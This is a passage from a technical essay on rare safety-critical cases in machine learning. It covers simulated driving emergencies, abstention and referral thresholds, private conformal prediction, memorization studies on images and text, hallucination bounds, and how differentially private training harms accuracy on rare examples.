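The estimate also depends on future patients resembling past ones. A new drug or a new virus can make unrecorded emergencies far more common than one would estimate from the singletons.

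### Simulated emergencies

Developers of self-driving cars have a similar shortage of examples. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the main obstacle is that dangerous events are rare in a very complicated environment, whether or not their frequencies form a long tail. An earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), estimates that a self-driving car as safe as a human driver would have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. It notes that medicine has the same problem with rare diseases.

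Their explanation concerns the gradient, the direction in which training changes a model's parameters. Suppose ordinary scenes contribute nothing to the average gradient for avoiding crashes. They still add random variation, which can hide the contribution of the few dangerous scenes. If gradients from both kinds of scene are typically about the same size, estimating the average from all the scenes gives at least 10ʳ times the variance of estimating it from only the dangerous ones. Here r, the rarity, is −log₁₀ of the share of scenes that are dangerous. For one dangerous scene in a million, r is 6, so the variance is at least a million times as large and the typical error at least a thousand times.

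Training on dangerous scenes alone would avoid this noise, but somebody has to identify them. The earlier version warns against keeping only crashes, because a model also has to learn from crashes the car narrowly avoided. Dangerous scenes become even scarcer as cars get safer.

Simulation can supply more emergencies for training. A common method starts with a recording of ordinary traffic and changes another vehicle's path so that it endangers the car being trained. Earlier generators chose the path using hand-written criteria, such as how close it came to a collision, and often produced unrealistically aggressive drivers. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced these criteria in *RCG* with a measure of how closely a path resembles real unsafe driving. They first trained the measure on large logs of everyday driving, then refined it with 385 vehicle paths from about 144 filmed crashes.

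Cars trained against the resulting scenarios had success rates 9.2% higher on average across seven evaluation settings. That gain comes from the whole method, including the everyday logs, so it does not measure how much the 144 crashes alone contributed.

### Do simulations still depend on real accidents?

The filmed crashes involved real people, and a simulation built from them may carry their data into training. Simulations built from official crash reports can do the same. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of 691 accidents simulated from reports by the US road-safety agency. If a developer makes 1,000 variations of one person's crash, that person's data may influence the model as much as 1,000 training examples would. A deletion request would then have to cover all the variations.

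Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, generate accident scenarios without crash records. Their system, COSTER, trains on ordinary traffic and constructs each accident backwards from the collision. One model predicts what vehicles could plausibly be at each point on the road and how fast they might be moving. COSTER then chooses the moment when the likely speeds around the target car vary most and places a second vehicle in contact with that car. Another model reconstructs, step by step, how the second vehicle could have got there.

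Cars trained on these scenarios had 31% fewer collisions in dangerous scenes from a large Waymo dataset. COSTER still uses recordings of real traffic, but it learns from them how vehicles normally move. Many recordings show this, so COSTER could lose any one of them with little effect.

A set of generated dangerous scenes can still omit the ones that matter. In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) searched for failures in a program that detects vehicles in images. They kept the vehicle unchanged and had an image generator replace its surroundings, adjusting the generator's starting noise to increase the detector's error. About 6.6% of the generated images caused a failure. The method can find combinations of light and background that no engineer would think to test, but people still wrote the prompts specifying fog, snow, glare and other conditions.

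A simulator can also produce dangerous situations more or less often than they really occur. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a roundabout where simulated vehicles keep different distances from each other than real ones do. The simulated crash rate may then be too low, making a self-driving car look safer than it is.

Simulated collisions are useful because engineers know how vehicles move, even if they have never seen the particular crash being simulated, but the hospital has no comparable model of a drug reaction whose cause nobody knows.

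### Handing unfamiliar cases to a person

A model that cannot identify a particular danger might still abstain when it should, by declining to answer or handing the case to a person. Usually, the system computes an uncertainty score for each case and answers only if the score is below a threshold. The simplest score is based on the model's confidence in its preferred answer. Another is higher when copies of the model saved during training often disagree with the final model's answer, especially copies saved late in training.

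The right threshold depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. If a wrong answer does c units of harm and a referral costs r units, the model should refer a case when

probability of error > r / c

Suppose the harm from a missed drug reaction is 10,000 times the burden of a doctor's review. The model should then refer every patient whose risk of a missed reaction exceeds 1 in 10,000. The model can apply this rule without remembering earlier reactions, but it needs accurate estimates of very small risks.

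Such estimates are hard to get. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing predictors tend either to raise too many alarms or to miss dangerous events. Their method did better, but only on two simulated control tasks, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk.

False alarms are a particular problem when danger is rare. If 1 in 100,000 patients will have a dangerous reaction, a detector that catches 99% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Doctors would probably start to ignore the alarms.

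Abstention also has a weakness that better calibration would not fix. It works best when a dangerous case looks strange, like an unfamiliar object on the road, but a patient with the woman's susceptibility may look ordinary. Only 12 of the 200 entries in her record matter, and if each of those 12 values is common, a detector of unusual patients has no basis for flagging the combination.

Language models have an additional problem because developers often reward them for guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for a person's birthday, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

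The paper proposes that existing benchmarks stop penalizing models for expressing uncertainty. This would not supply the missing birthday, but an answer of "I don't know" gives the user a reason to check elsewhere. Since the model gave three different dates, a system could also repeat a question several times and refer the case if the answers differ.

### Abstention under private training

Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) found in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* that private training weakens both a model's accuracy and its ability to identify the cases it has failed to learn. This makes abstention a less attractive answer to the privacy conflict.

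They first trained a simple classifier on 1,000 points from one class and a single distant point from another. Without differential privacy, the model classified the distant point correctly. At privacy budgets of ε = 7, 3 and 1, it misclassified the point, and its confidence in the error grew as the privacy guarantee became stronger. A system that refers only low-confidence cases would therefore miss this error. If the woman's susceptibility worked the same way, protecting her record could lead the model to answer "do not warn" with high confidence.

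Rabanser and colleagues then tested six abstention methods on four image datasets. At ε = 7 and ε = 3, private models could generally match the accuracy of non-private ones by declining to answer 20–30% of cases. A hospital with 100,000 patients would then have to refer 20,000–30,000 of them. At ε = 1, the share of cases declined rose sharply on most datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the private models could answer fewer than 30% of cases at every privacy level tested.

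Part of this loss arises because private models make more mistakes to begin with. To separate out this effect, the researchers compared each model with an ideal selector, which would answer every case the model gets right before any it gets wrong. For the simplest confidence score on CIFAR-10, the gap from this ideal grew from 0.019 without privacy to 0.205 at ε = 1. So the private models' confidence scores were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

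A standard way to measure uncertainty is to train several models and see whether they disagree, but each training run uses the private data again. Five models can keep the same overall privacy guarantee only if each uses at most about ε/√5, or 45% of the original privacy budget. Comparing copies of a model saved during a single run uses no extra privacy budget, and this method performed best overall in the experiments.

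These results do not show that privacy must prevent a model from recognizing unfamiliar cases. All six methods relied on the classifier's outputs, and a classifier can assign high confidence to a point far from its training data. The distant point was about ten standard deviations from the centre of the common class. A separate detector could learn where the 1,000 common points lie without depending on any one of them, and flag any point that far away. It would still miss a susceptible patient whose values are ordinary.

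Conformal prediction is a more formal approach in which the model gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The method uses separate calibration data to adjust the size of the sets so that, say, 90% of them contain the right answer. If a set contained both "warn" and "do not warn", the system would refer the patient to a doctor. The adjustment can leak information about the patients in the calibration data, so their privacy may need protection too.

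Differential privacy alone gives only a weak version of the 90% guarantee when the same records are used for both training and calibration. *Beyond Data Splitting* (2026) proves this by starting from a hypothetical case where the data included the new patient's record. If the method is wrong at most 10% of the time in that case, removing the record can multiply the error rate by up to e^ε. At ε = 1 with a negligible δ, the error rate could reach 27%, so the method guarantees only 73% coverage.

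Other methods do better by using more than the privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* (2026) proves a coverage guarantee under two further conditions. In experiments in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search* (2025), a private method achieved coverage close to that of the non-private version, but it needs a large calibration set to be accurate. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) says that private training tends to make the prediction sets larger, which would mean more referrals. It also cites evidence that releasing the sets helps an attacker work out who was in the training data.

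Like average accuracy, even a perfect 90% guarantee can hide a failure on every patient with the woman's susceptibility.

### When waiting does harm

Referring a patient is safe only if the patient can wait. Suppose a patient with a severe infection needs the antibiotic immediately, and waiting for a specialist would do 500 units of harm instead of 1. By the same rule, the model should refer the patient only if the risk of a missed reaction exceeds 5%. A risk of 1% would justify a referral in a routine case but not in this one.

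Self-driving cars have even less time. A car that meets an unfamiliar obstacle at motorway speed cannot wait for a remote operator, and stopping in a live lane may cause another crash. A car that abstains in such cases still needs a default action that is reasonably safe without further advice, such as slowing down early and leaving more space. Designers have to choose that action in advance, so they make part of the judgement before the emergency happens.

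The person who receives the case also has to know something useful. If no doctor has seen the reaction before, the one who receives the referral may not identify the danger. That doctor could still choose a different antibiotic or give the first dose under observation, but only if the referral includes some reason to be cautious.

### Can general principles replace examples?

People handle many emergencies that they have never practised. Liu and Feng point out that a person typically learns to drive in under 100 hours, which leaves little time to meet rare dangers, and they suggest that better reasoning could help machines do the same. They see large language models as promising for this but note that hallucinations remain a problem. The comparison also somewhat understates human preparation, since new drivers already have years of other experience with moving objects and other people.

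Some developers aim for this kind of generalization when they train language models. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models explains the reasons behind its guidance so that a model can apply broad principles in situations no rule anticipated. Deliberative alignment, an earlier method from OpenAI, taught models the text of safety policies and trained them to reason about those policies before answering. Neither approach requires a model to memorize an individual's record of an emergency, so both are compatible with privacy in principle.

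These describe the training's purpose but do not show how well a model will act in an emergency its developers did not foresee. This is hard to test because a model trained on much of the web may already have read about a supposedly new dilemma. A good answer to a written question is also weaker evidence than safe conduct itself, particularly when the model has to act quickly or use unreliable information.

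Driving offers a more direct, if imperfect, comparison between general rules and learned behaviour. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, turned dashcam videos of road works in 17 US cities into simulations. They tested planners, the programs that choose a car's path, after training them on a million ordinary driving scenes. The planners received the positions of all surrounding objects, so errors in recognizing a cone or a barrier could not explain the results. Scores are out of 100:

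| Type of planner | Score in road works |
| --- | --- |
| Three learned planners | 17.7 to 32.7 |
| Planner with hand-written rules | 53.0 |
| Learned planner combined with safety rules | 57.5 |

The rules transferred better to a rare situation than behaviour learned from common ones. But even the best planner did poorly, and all of them failed to make lane changes that the road works required. Following the centre of a lane works well until cones direct traffic out of it. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that learned planners would benefit from more examples of road works. Those examples could come from many drivers, though, so a planner would not have to memorize any one person's video.

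These were fixed rules in driving software, and a language model that understood the purpose of the cones might apply its principles more flexibly. Either way, the scene contained the information needed for a safe decision, so the car did not need to have memorized a particular driver's accident.

### Emergencies that require a specific fact

Principles are much less useful when the deciding fact is absent from the situation. The difference is clearest when the same patient needs help at two different times:

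| Emergency | What safe conduct requires | Would a general principle be enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An unknown object falls onto the road ahead | Judgement about speed and space | Often, if the car can slow down or steer around it |
| A patient collapses after an antibiotic | Prompt treatment of the visible symptoms | Often, even if the exact cause is unknown |
| The same patient is about to receive the antibiotic | Knowledge that two blood markers predict the reaction | No, unless other evidence reveals the danger |

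A language model cannot use a principle such as "avoid serious harm" to identify which patient is at risk before the dose. It might reason from the chemistry of similar drugs, but if nobody understands the reaction, it has no sound basis for a warning. It could warn everyone, which would deny a useful antibiotic to 99,999 people in 100,000, or guess. Private training, which keeps a model from learning facts that appear only once, may make such guesses more common.

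Even if the hospital doesn't know who is susceptible, it can reduce the harm by observing patients after their first dose and keeping emergency treatment ready. If these precautions prevented 90% of the harm from a missed reaction, that harm would fall from 10,000 units to 1,000, and the safety benefit of memorizing the woman's record would also fall by 90%.

Observing the patient after the first dose works for a reaction that begins within minutes and responds to treatment. It would not help if the antibiotic caused irreversible liver damage that appeared three weeks later. To prevent that harm, someone would have to know about the reaction before prescribing the drug, and the woman's record might be the only place where that knowledge exists.

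## How much accuracy in vision and language depends on memorized examples

The woman's record might be the only source of a warning, but only experiments can show how often a model's accuracy depends on a single example. Feldman's theorem gives how much error a model adds by ignoring singletons when the frequencies of all subpopulations are known, but nobody knows those frequencies for photographs or text. Researchers have instead trained models with and without particular examples and compared the results.

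### Estimating memorization in photographs

Computing the memorization score directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs, because each image needs its own set of models. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang avoided this by training 2,000 models on ImageNet, each with a random 30% of the images left out. Each image was therefore in the training data of about 1,400 models and missing from about 600, and its score is the difference between the two groups' accuracy on it. The same 2,000 models provide scores for all 1.3 million images and the influence of each training image on each test image.

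With 2,000 models, the standard error is at most about 0.05, according to the paper's error formula. The scores may be slightly too high for the full dataset, because an image is more likely to be the only one of its kind in a random 70% of the data than in all of it.

Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their class. Those with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, as Feldman's theory predicts.

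Few developers can train a model thousands of times. Li and colleagues describe a measure that needs only a single training run: how persistently the model gets an example wrong during that run. This measure has a correlation of 0.85 with a closely related score that requires repeated retraining.

### What image models lose without memorized examples

About 32% of ImageNet's training images (some 400,000) had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them before training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of randomly chosen images.

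The gap of 0.8 points probably understates the value of memorized images. About a third of the random set is also memorized, so the 2.6 points lost by removing that set include part of the same effect. The memorized set also contains wrong labels, which are unlikely to help much. Still, a model can be trained without a third of its data, including most of the unusual images, and remain almost as accurate on average.

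Feldman and Zhang also looked for single training images that helped particular test images. They counted pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 0.15:

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of the test set | Test images that depend on a single training image |
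| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

MNIST has few such pairs because its digits vary little and each class has many examples. In the other two datasets, nearly nine in ten of the affected test images depend on just one training image, as the theory predicts for singletons.

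The researchers then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000 (about 2%), and retrained the network. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from 888 test images similar to the removed ones, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

Two features of the experiment probably inflate this figure. Influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. The researchers also chose the images because they helped with this particular test set, so removing the same images would probably reduce accuracy less on a new test set. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of these involved similar-looking pictures that did not come from the same series.

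If the affected ImageNet images also lost about 27 points of accuracy, overall accuracy on ImageNet would fall by about 0.8 points. That would be a modest drop, well below the 7 points in Feldman's Zipf example.

Most memorized images did not strongly help with any test image. The 1,641 pairs involve at most 1,641 of the roughly 400,000 memorized ImageNet images. The test set has only 50,000 images, so it misses some cases that would benefit. A test set as large as the training set should yield about 43,000 such pairs, so at most about a tenth of the memorized images would strongly help with another image. If a hospital's data behaved the same way, then for every patient whose memorized record clearly helped someone else, the model would memorize about nine whose records had little benefit to others.

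The memorization also happens in the layers before the last one. Feldman and Zhang took the features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Just 38 images had memorization scores of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The images had already shaped the features, so a model can depend on a record that was not used to train its last layer.

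### Does regularization make memorization unnecessary?

An older experiment seems to contradict these results. Arpit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on random labels and found that regularization reduced the networks' ability to fit them but had little effect on accuracy with real labels. They explained this by arguing that learning does not require memorization.

Feldman and Zhang object that even the regularized networks fitted nearly all of the real training data and a significant fraction of the random labels. Random labels also require much more memorization than real ones, because no pattern predicts any of them. A network could lose much of its ability to fit random labels and still memorize the unusual images in a real dataset.

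Memorizing an exception may protect a general pattern. The overview *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of penguins, which differ from other birds in many ways. A model that adjusted its general pattern for birds to fit penguins might do worse on other birds, so it is better to treat penguins as a special case.

The overview also describes "benign overfitting", in which a model memorizes noise but follows the general pattern for any case that is not close to a memorized one. A mistyped hospital record might then do no harm to most patients but still produce a wrong answer for the few whose records closely resemble it.

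### Classifying and translating sentences

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran a similar removal test on text. One task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 6,920 sentences for training. The most memorized sentences were unusual. In the most memorized negative sentences, 36% of phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative sentences overall. One such review praises a film's "tremendous promise" before condemning it, and the model had to memorize that praise as an exception.

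Removing the 30% of sentences with the highest scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, about twice the 0.70 points lost by removing a random 30%. Memorized examples were also more valuable than random ones for sorting questions by topic and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Zheng and Jiang computed their scores with influence functions instead of retraining. These functions estimate from a single trained model what would happen if an example had slightly less weight. Usynin and colleagues warn that such estimates correlate poorly with the results of leaving examples out, especially in large networks. The removal test is less vulnerable to this problem because Zheng and Jiang retrained the model five times without the chosen sentences. Those sentences were valuable even if their scores measure memorization inexactly.

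Results for translation are more mixed. In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) studied translation from English into five languages, with a million sentence pairs for each. They trained 40 models on random halves of the data to estimate memorization scores, which tended to be higher for sentences with rare words. They then retrained English–Dutch models without various groups of examples. Removing highly memorized examples generally hurt performance the most, and removing examples with low scores hurt it the least.

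These examples may be useful even when no test sentence resembles them. They overlap less with each other than ordinary sentences do, and models trained without them assigned too little probability to rare words.

But translations of memorized sentences were also fragile. Dankers and colleagues inserted a single stray word or punctuation mark into a sentence and checked whether the translation became useless. Training on highly memorized examples made such failures less common overall, but the training sentences that did fail tended to have high memorization scores. A memorized drug warning might similarly disappear if the next patient's record contains one unexpected, irrelevant entry.

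The models often failed to learn translations that had little to do with the original sentence, even after 100 passes through the data, so some useless examples are not memorized. Dankers and colleagues could predict memorization scores fairly well (with a correlation of about 0.7) from simple features such as sentence length and word frequency. Before training a model, a hospital might use a similar method to find the records the model is most likely to memorize.

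### The influence of a single document

A language model has no labels to memorize, so Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured accuracy as the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. They studied three collections of web text, each with about 2.1 million documents. For each collection, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the data, and compared the models that had seen a given document with those that had not.

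Unusual texts, such as tables, multilingual pages and articles in all capital letters, had the highest scores. News reports of specific events came next. Documents built from a common template had low scores, because a model trained without one of them still trains on many others like it.

Few documents had much influence on unseen text, and the strongest influence was between texts that were almost identical:

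| Training document and unseen document | Influence |
| --- | --- |
| The same Reuters article at two web addresses | 0.38 |
| Nearly the same report about a former pope on two websites | 0.12 |
| Two slightly different reports of one ice-hockey game | 0.07 |
| Two reports of a turkey recall because of salmonella | 0.04 |

Most unseen documents received almost no influence from any single training document. Influence also dropped for training documents with memorization scores above 0.4. Many of these were low-quality text that is hard to predict and useless for anything else.

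This suggests that a single document rarely matters much to a language model, but the measure is not very sensitive to facts. If a 500-token report contains a five-token fact that the model can learn from only one training document, learning it would raise the share of correct predictions by just 0.01. Zhang and colleagues could see no relationship between documents when the influence was below 0.02, so their test could easily miss an important fact.

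The researchers also used small models, with about 112 million parameters. They expect that larger models might show strong influence between documents that share information but not wording.

### Recall of rare facts

Factual questions measure the learning of single facts more directly. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the trivia questions that had about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

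Rare questions were not inherently harder. On another set of questions, people who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest related documents.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents significantly lowered accuracy on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Accuracy hardly changed on questions that originally had few, because the model trained on the full collection could seldom answer those anyway.

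These models were therefore unlike Feldman's best learner, which fits every singleton. Deleting the only document about a rare fact would have reduced their accuracy only slightly, since they had probably not learned the fact. For the same reason, nobody could have relied on them for a rare warning.

Larger models did better on rare questions, and accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend to estimate the size needed for high accuracy. They give a quadrillion parameters in their introduction and more than a quintillion in their detailed analysis of one set of questions. These sizes are thousands to millions of times that of the largest model tested, and the estimates assume that developers change only size. Retrieval required far fewer resources. Giving a model the right passage from Wikipedia greatly improved its answers, especially to rare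 questions.

Later evidence is limited but supports the same conclusion. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from that year, was less accurate on obscure subjects than on well-known ones. *RPDR* (2026) still describes rare facts as a significant challenge for language models, but for evidence it cites Kandpal and colleagues, who studied models from 2022 or earlier.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports a May 2025 test in which three popular models had to give the title of one researcher's dissertation without searching the web. All three got both the title and the year wrong. One question cannot establish an error rate, and the best models of late 2026 may recall more.

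### Facts that appear once and hallucination

A model that lacks a fact may state something false instead of admitting that it does not know. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala prove a lower limit on how often this happens:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The bound applies to arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from other data. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur that often. Ordinary pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate probabilities.

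Kalai and Vempala use the example of posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. Suppose half of the posts in the training data describe a lunch that appears only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about half of future posts will then describe a new lunch. A calibrated model must therefore give about half of its probability to statements absent from its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. As a result, about half of the lunch posts it generates would contain hallucinations.

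The errors in this result concern facts missing from the training data, so a model that had perfectly memorized every fact in that data would have the same problem. The result is therefore not evidence that models fail to memorize singletons.

The 2025 successor, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extends the bound to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". For a perfectly calibrated model, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

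error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the data, and W is the number of possible wrong answers. For birthdays, W is 364. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the model must give a false date at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, the minimum is only about 8% because the last term is larger. The paper proves that some calibrated model has an error rate close to s, so the bound cannot be much higher for large datasets.

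A system can avoid hallucinations by giving up calibration. For example, one that answers only from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. Training after pretraining can also reduce calibration. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

The bound also does not imply that models must hallucinate about facts that appear several times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles. It therefore gives no statistical reason for a model to be wrong about a drug's well-known side effects, but it does apply to dangers that few people have reported.

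### Storage capacity and repeated training

Lack of storage capacity probably does not explain why models miss rare facts. Morris and colleagues estimated capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 0.8 bits, for small models that memorized random labels. The two results come from different kinds of data and model families, and the 2026 paper reports its measurements as amounts the models stored, not as upper limits.

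Even at the lower figure, a model with a billion parameters could store around 90 million birthdays, at about 8.5 bits each, if it stored nothing else. This is a long extrapolation, since the smallest model in the experiment stored only about 5,000 bits.

How often a model trains on a fact seems to matter more. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 60 passes through the data, and memorization rose steadily with the number of passes. Large language models usually make about one pass, and Kandpal and colleagues suggest that more passes over less data might help these models learn rare facts. The amount of data matters too. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on increasingly large datasets memorized individual texts until their capacity was full. With still more data, this memorization declined as the models began to rely on general patterns.

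Training a model for many passes on a hospital's 100,000 records is therefore more like the vision experiments than like web-scale pretraining. The hospital's model would probably memorize the woman's record, although a large language model trained on it only once might not.

### Who benefits from a memorized example?

In vision, memorizing one image helps a model with images of other objects. For example, memorizing an unusual photograph of a bobsled can help it recognize a different bobsled photographed from a similar angle. Memorizing a person's birthday, by contrast, usually helps only with questions about that birthday.

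This difference matters for privacy. A model can use what it learned from the bobsled photograph without revealing who was in it, but it can't correctly answer the question about the birthday without disclosing the date.

The woman's record contains both kinds of information. Her reaction is like the photograph because it helps with other patients who share her susceptibility, while her district is like the birthday because it helps only somebody who asks about her. The vision results are therefore the better guide to what the hospital would lose by not memorizing her reaction, and the factual recall results are better for her district.

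But language tasks also vary in how much they depend on memorized examples. If only one published report shows that a drug damages the liver, a model that cannot deduce this has to memorize it, and the fact could help everyone who might take the drug. Other language tasks depend little on any single example. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* cites studies that traced answers to reasoning problems back to the training data, and concludes that models relied mainly on general procedures. It also notes that when researchers made a familiar puzzle much simpler, models often gave the memorized answer to the original version. The same error could put at risk a patient who resembles a well-known case but differs in one crucial respect.

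None of these experiments weights errors by harm. Most of their test cases are everyday photographs, film reviews, translations and trivia questions. Suppose 13 of the 1,298 ImageNet test images that depend on a single training image showed emergencies, and an error on one of them did 1,000 times the usual harm. If accuracy on those 13 fell by 27 points, the expected harm would be the same as from about 3,500 ordinary errors, or a 7-point drop in accuracy on the whole test set. If many training examples supported each emergency image instead, losing any one example would do almost no harm.

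## What differentially private training does to rare cases

Differential privacy (DP) restricts how much a model can depend on a single training example, so it reduces accuracy most where such dependence is useful. Part of the loss follows from the definition of DP, so no DP training method can avoid it. The rest comes from the way DP-SGD caps gradients and adds noise.

### The limit for one record

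Let p be the probability that a model is right about a case when a certain record is missing from its training data, and q the probability when the record is included. If δ is negligible, q is at most e^ε · p, as in the earlier example of the woman with the antibiotic reaction. The probability of a wrong answer can also shrink by no more than a factor of e^ε. Together these limits give

q ≤ min(e^ε · p, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − p))

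For the woman, p is 0.1, so the limit rises from 0.27 at ε = 1 to 0.74 at ε = 2.

The limit is much tighter for facts with many possible answers. Suppose a model has to name the one drug in 10,000 that interacts dangerously with a new medicine, and could only guess without the relevant record. At ε = 2, that record can raise its chance of being right from 0.0001 to about 0.0007. This limit stops an attacker from extracting the woman's insurance number, but it also stops the model from learning a rare fact that is equally hard to guess.

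### How many records does a fact need?

If k records support the same answer, removing each one changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so the limit for k records is the same formula with kε in place of ε. For the drug interaction at ε = 2, the probability can be at most 0.30 with four records. With five, the limit allows almost certain recall, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000, which is more than 10,000.

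The table gives the number of records needed before the limit permits a 99% chance of a right answer:

| Chance of a right answer without the records | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

These are minimums for any private method, and a particular method may need far more.

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) prove a related result for strict privacy budgets in *How unfair is private learning?*. When δ is small enough, the result covers every subpopulation with fewer than about 0.69/ε training examples. If other data don't help predict the label, a private learner mislabels such a subpopulation with a probability greater than one third of the best guess's error rate. At ε = 0.1, this applies to subpopulations with up to five examples, and the minimum error is 17% for two equally likely labels and 30% for ten. At ε = 1, the threshold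 falls below one example, so the result doesn't cover any subpopulation that appears in the training data.

They also show that average accuracy can hide the damage. For ε up to 1.11, they construct long-tailed data on which a private learner's overall error is below 2.5%, but its error on the rare subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher. The learner in this theorem makes no mistakes on any subpopulation it has seen more than once.

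Part of that gap would exist even without privacy protection. If rare subpopulations average one training example each, about 37% have none and another 37% have exactly one. A non-private learner would also have to guess on those with none.

### Why capping and noise hurt unusual examples most

DP-SGD usually learns less about rare cases than the limit permits. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, trace this to the error in a group's average gradient. They simplify the problem to a single training step. If the batch contains b records from the group, the cap is C and the step has a privacy budget of ε, the expected error is at most

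C/(bε) + (1/b) · Σ max(0, |gᵢ| − C)

where |gᵢ| is the length of record i's gradient. The noise causes the part C/(bε), and the sum measures how much the cap cuts off. The true error is at least half of this total.

With a cap of 1 and a budget of 1 for the step, the error for a group of 100 ordinary records with gradients of length 0.5 is at most 0.01, or 2% of the group's average gradient. The woman's record is alone in its group and has a gradient of length 8. The cap cuts off 7 and the noise contributes 1, so the error can be as large as the gradient itself.

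A higher cap would not help her. If the hospital raised it to 8, the cap would cut off nothing, but the noise would grow to 8. For a single record, no cap brings the amount cut off plus the noise below 8 unless the privacy budget for the step exceeds 1, which is rarely possible in a run with thousands of steps.

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) theoretically analyzes a small neural network throughout training. Each input combines a signal shared by its whole class with a pattern that varies between examples but has some class-specific structure. The network can recognize typical examples by the signal, but it has to memorize patterns to recognize unusual ones.

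In the paper's error bounds, the signal's strength grows with the number of examples in the class, while the strength of the memorized patterns grows only with the square root of that number. A class with 10,000 examples strengthens its signal 10,000-fold but its patterns only 100-fold. Noise also interferes more with the patterns, because they spread over d directions and pick up roughly √d times as much noise as the signal, which lies in only one. The paper's synthetic data has 1,000 dimensions, so √d is about 32.

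The paper concludes that DP-SGD disproportionately harms long-tailed data. The theorem gives only upper bounds on the error, and a higher upper bound does not prove a higher error. The experiments are better evidence. At ε = 8, private training weakened memorized patterns far more than shared signals. On photographs and handwritten digits, ordinary networks were about equally accurate on typical and unusual images, but private networks were clearly worse on the unusual ones.

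### Unequal losses on images

The best-known experiment on this effect used a digit that the researchers had made rare. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, kept only 500 of the 5,851 training images of the digit 8 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The other digits kept about 6,000 images each. They then switched the cap and the noise on separately:

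| Training | Accuracy on the digit 8 |
| --- | --- |
| No cap and no noise | 97% |
| Cap only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Cap and noise (ε ≈ 6.2) | 77% |

With both switched on, accuracy on the digit 2, which had all its images, fell only from 99% to 98%.

Most of the damage therefore came from combining capped gradients with added noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that large, uncapped gradients from the rare class can overcome the noise, and that the network can still learn something from capped gradients if there is no noise. With both capping and noise, the average gradient for the digit 8 was still about 110 after 60 passes through the data, so the network was far from having learned it. When the training set had only 50 images of the digit, the privately trained network failed to learn it at any ε below 10.

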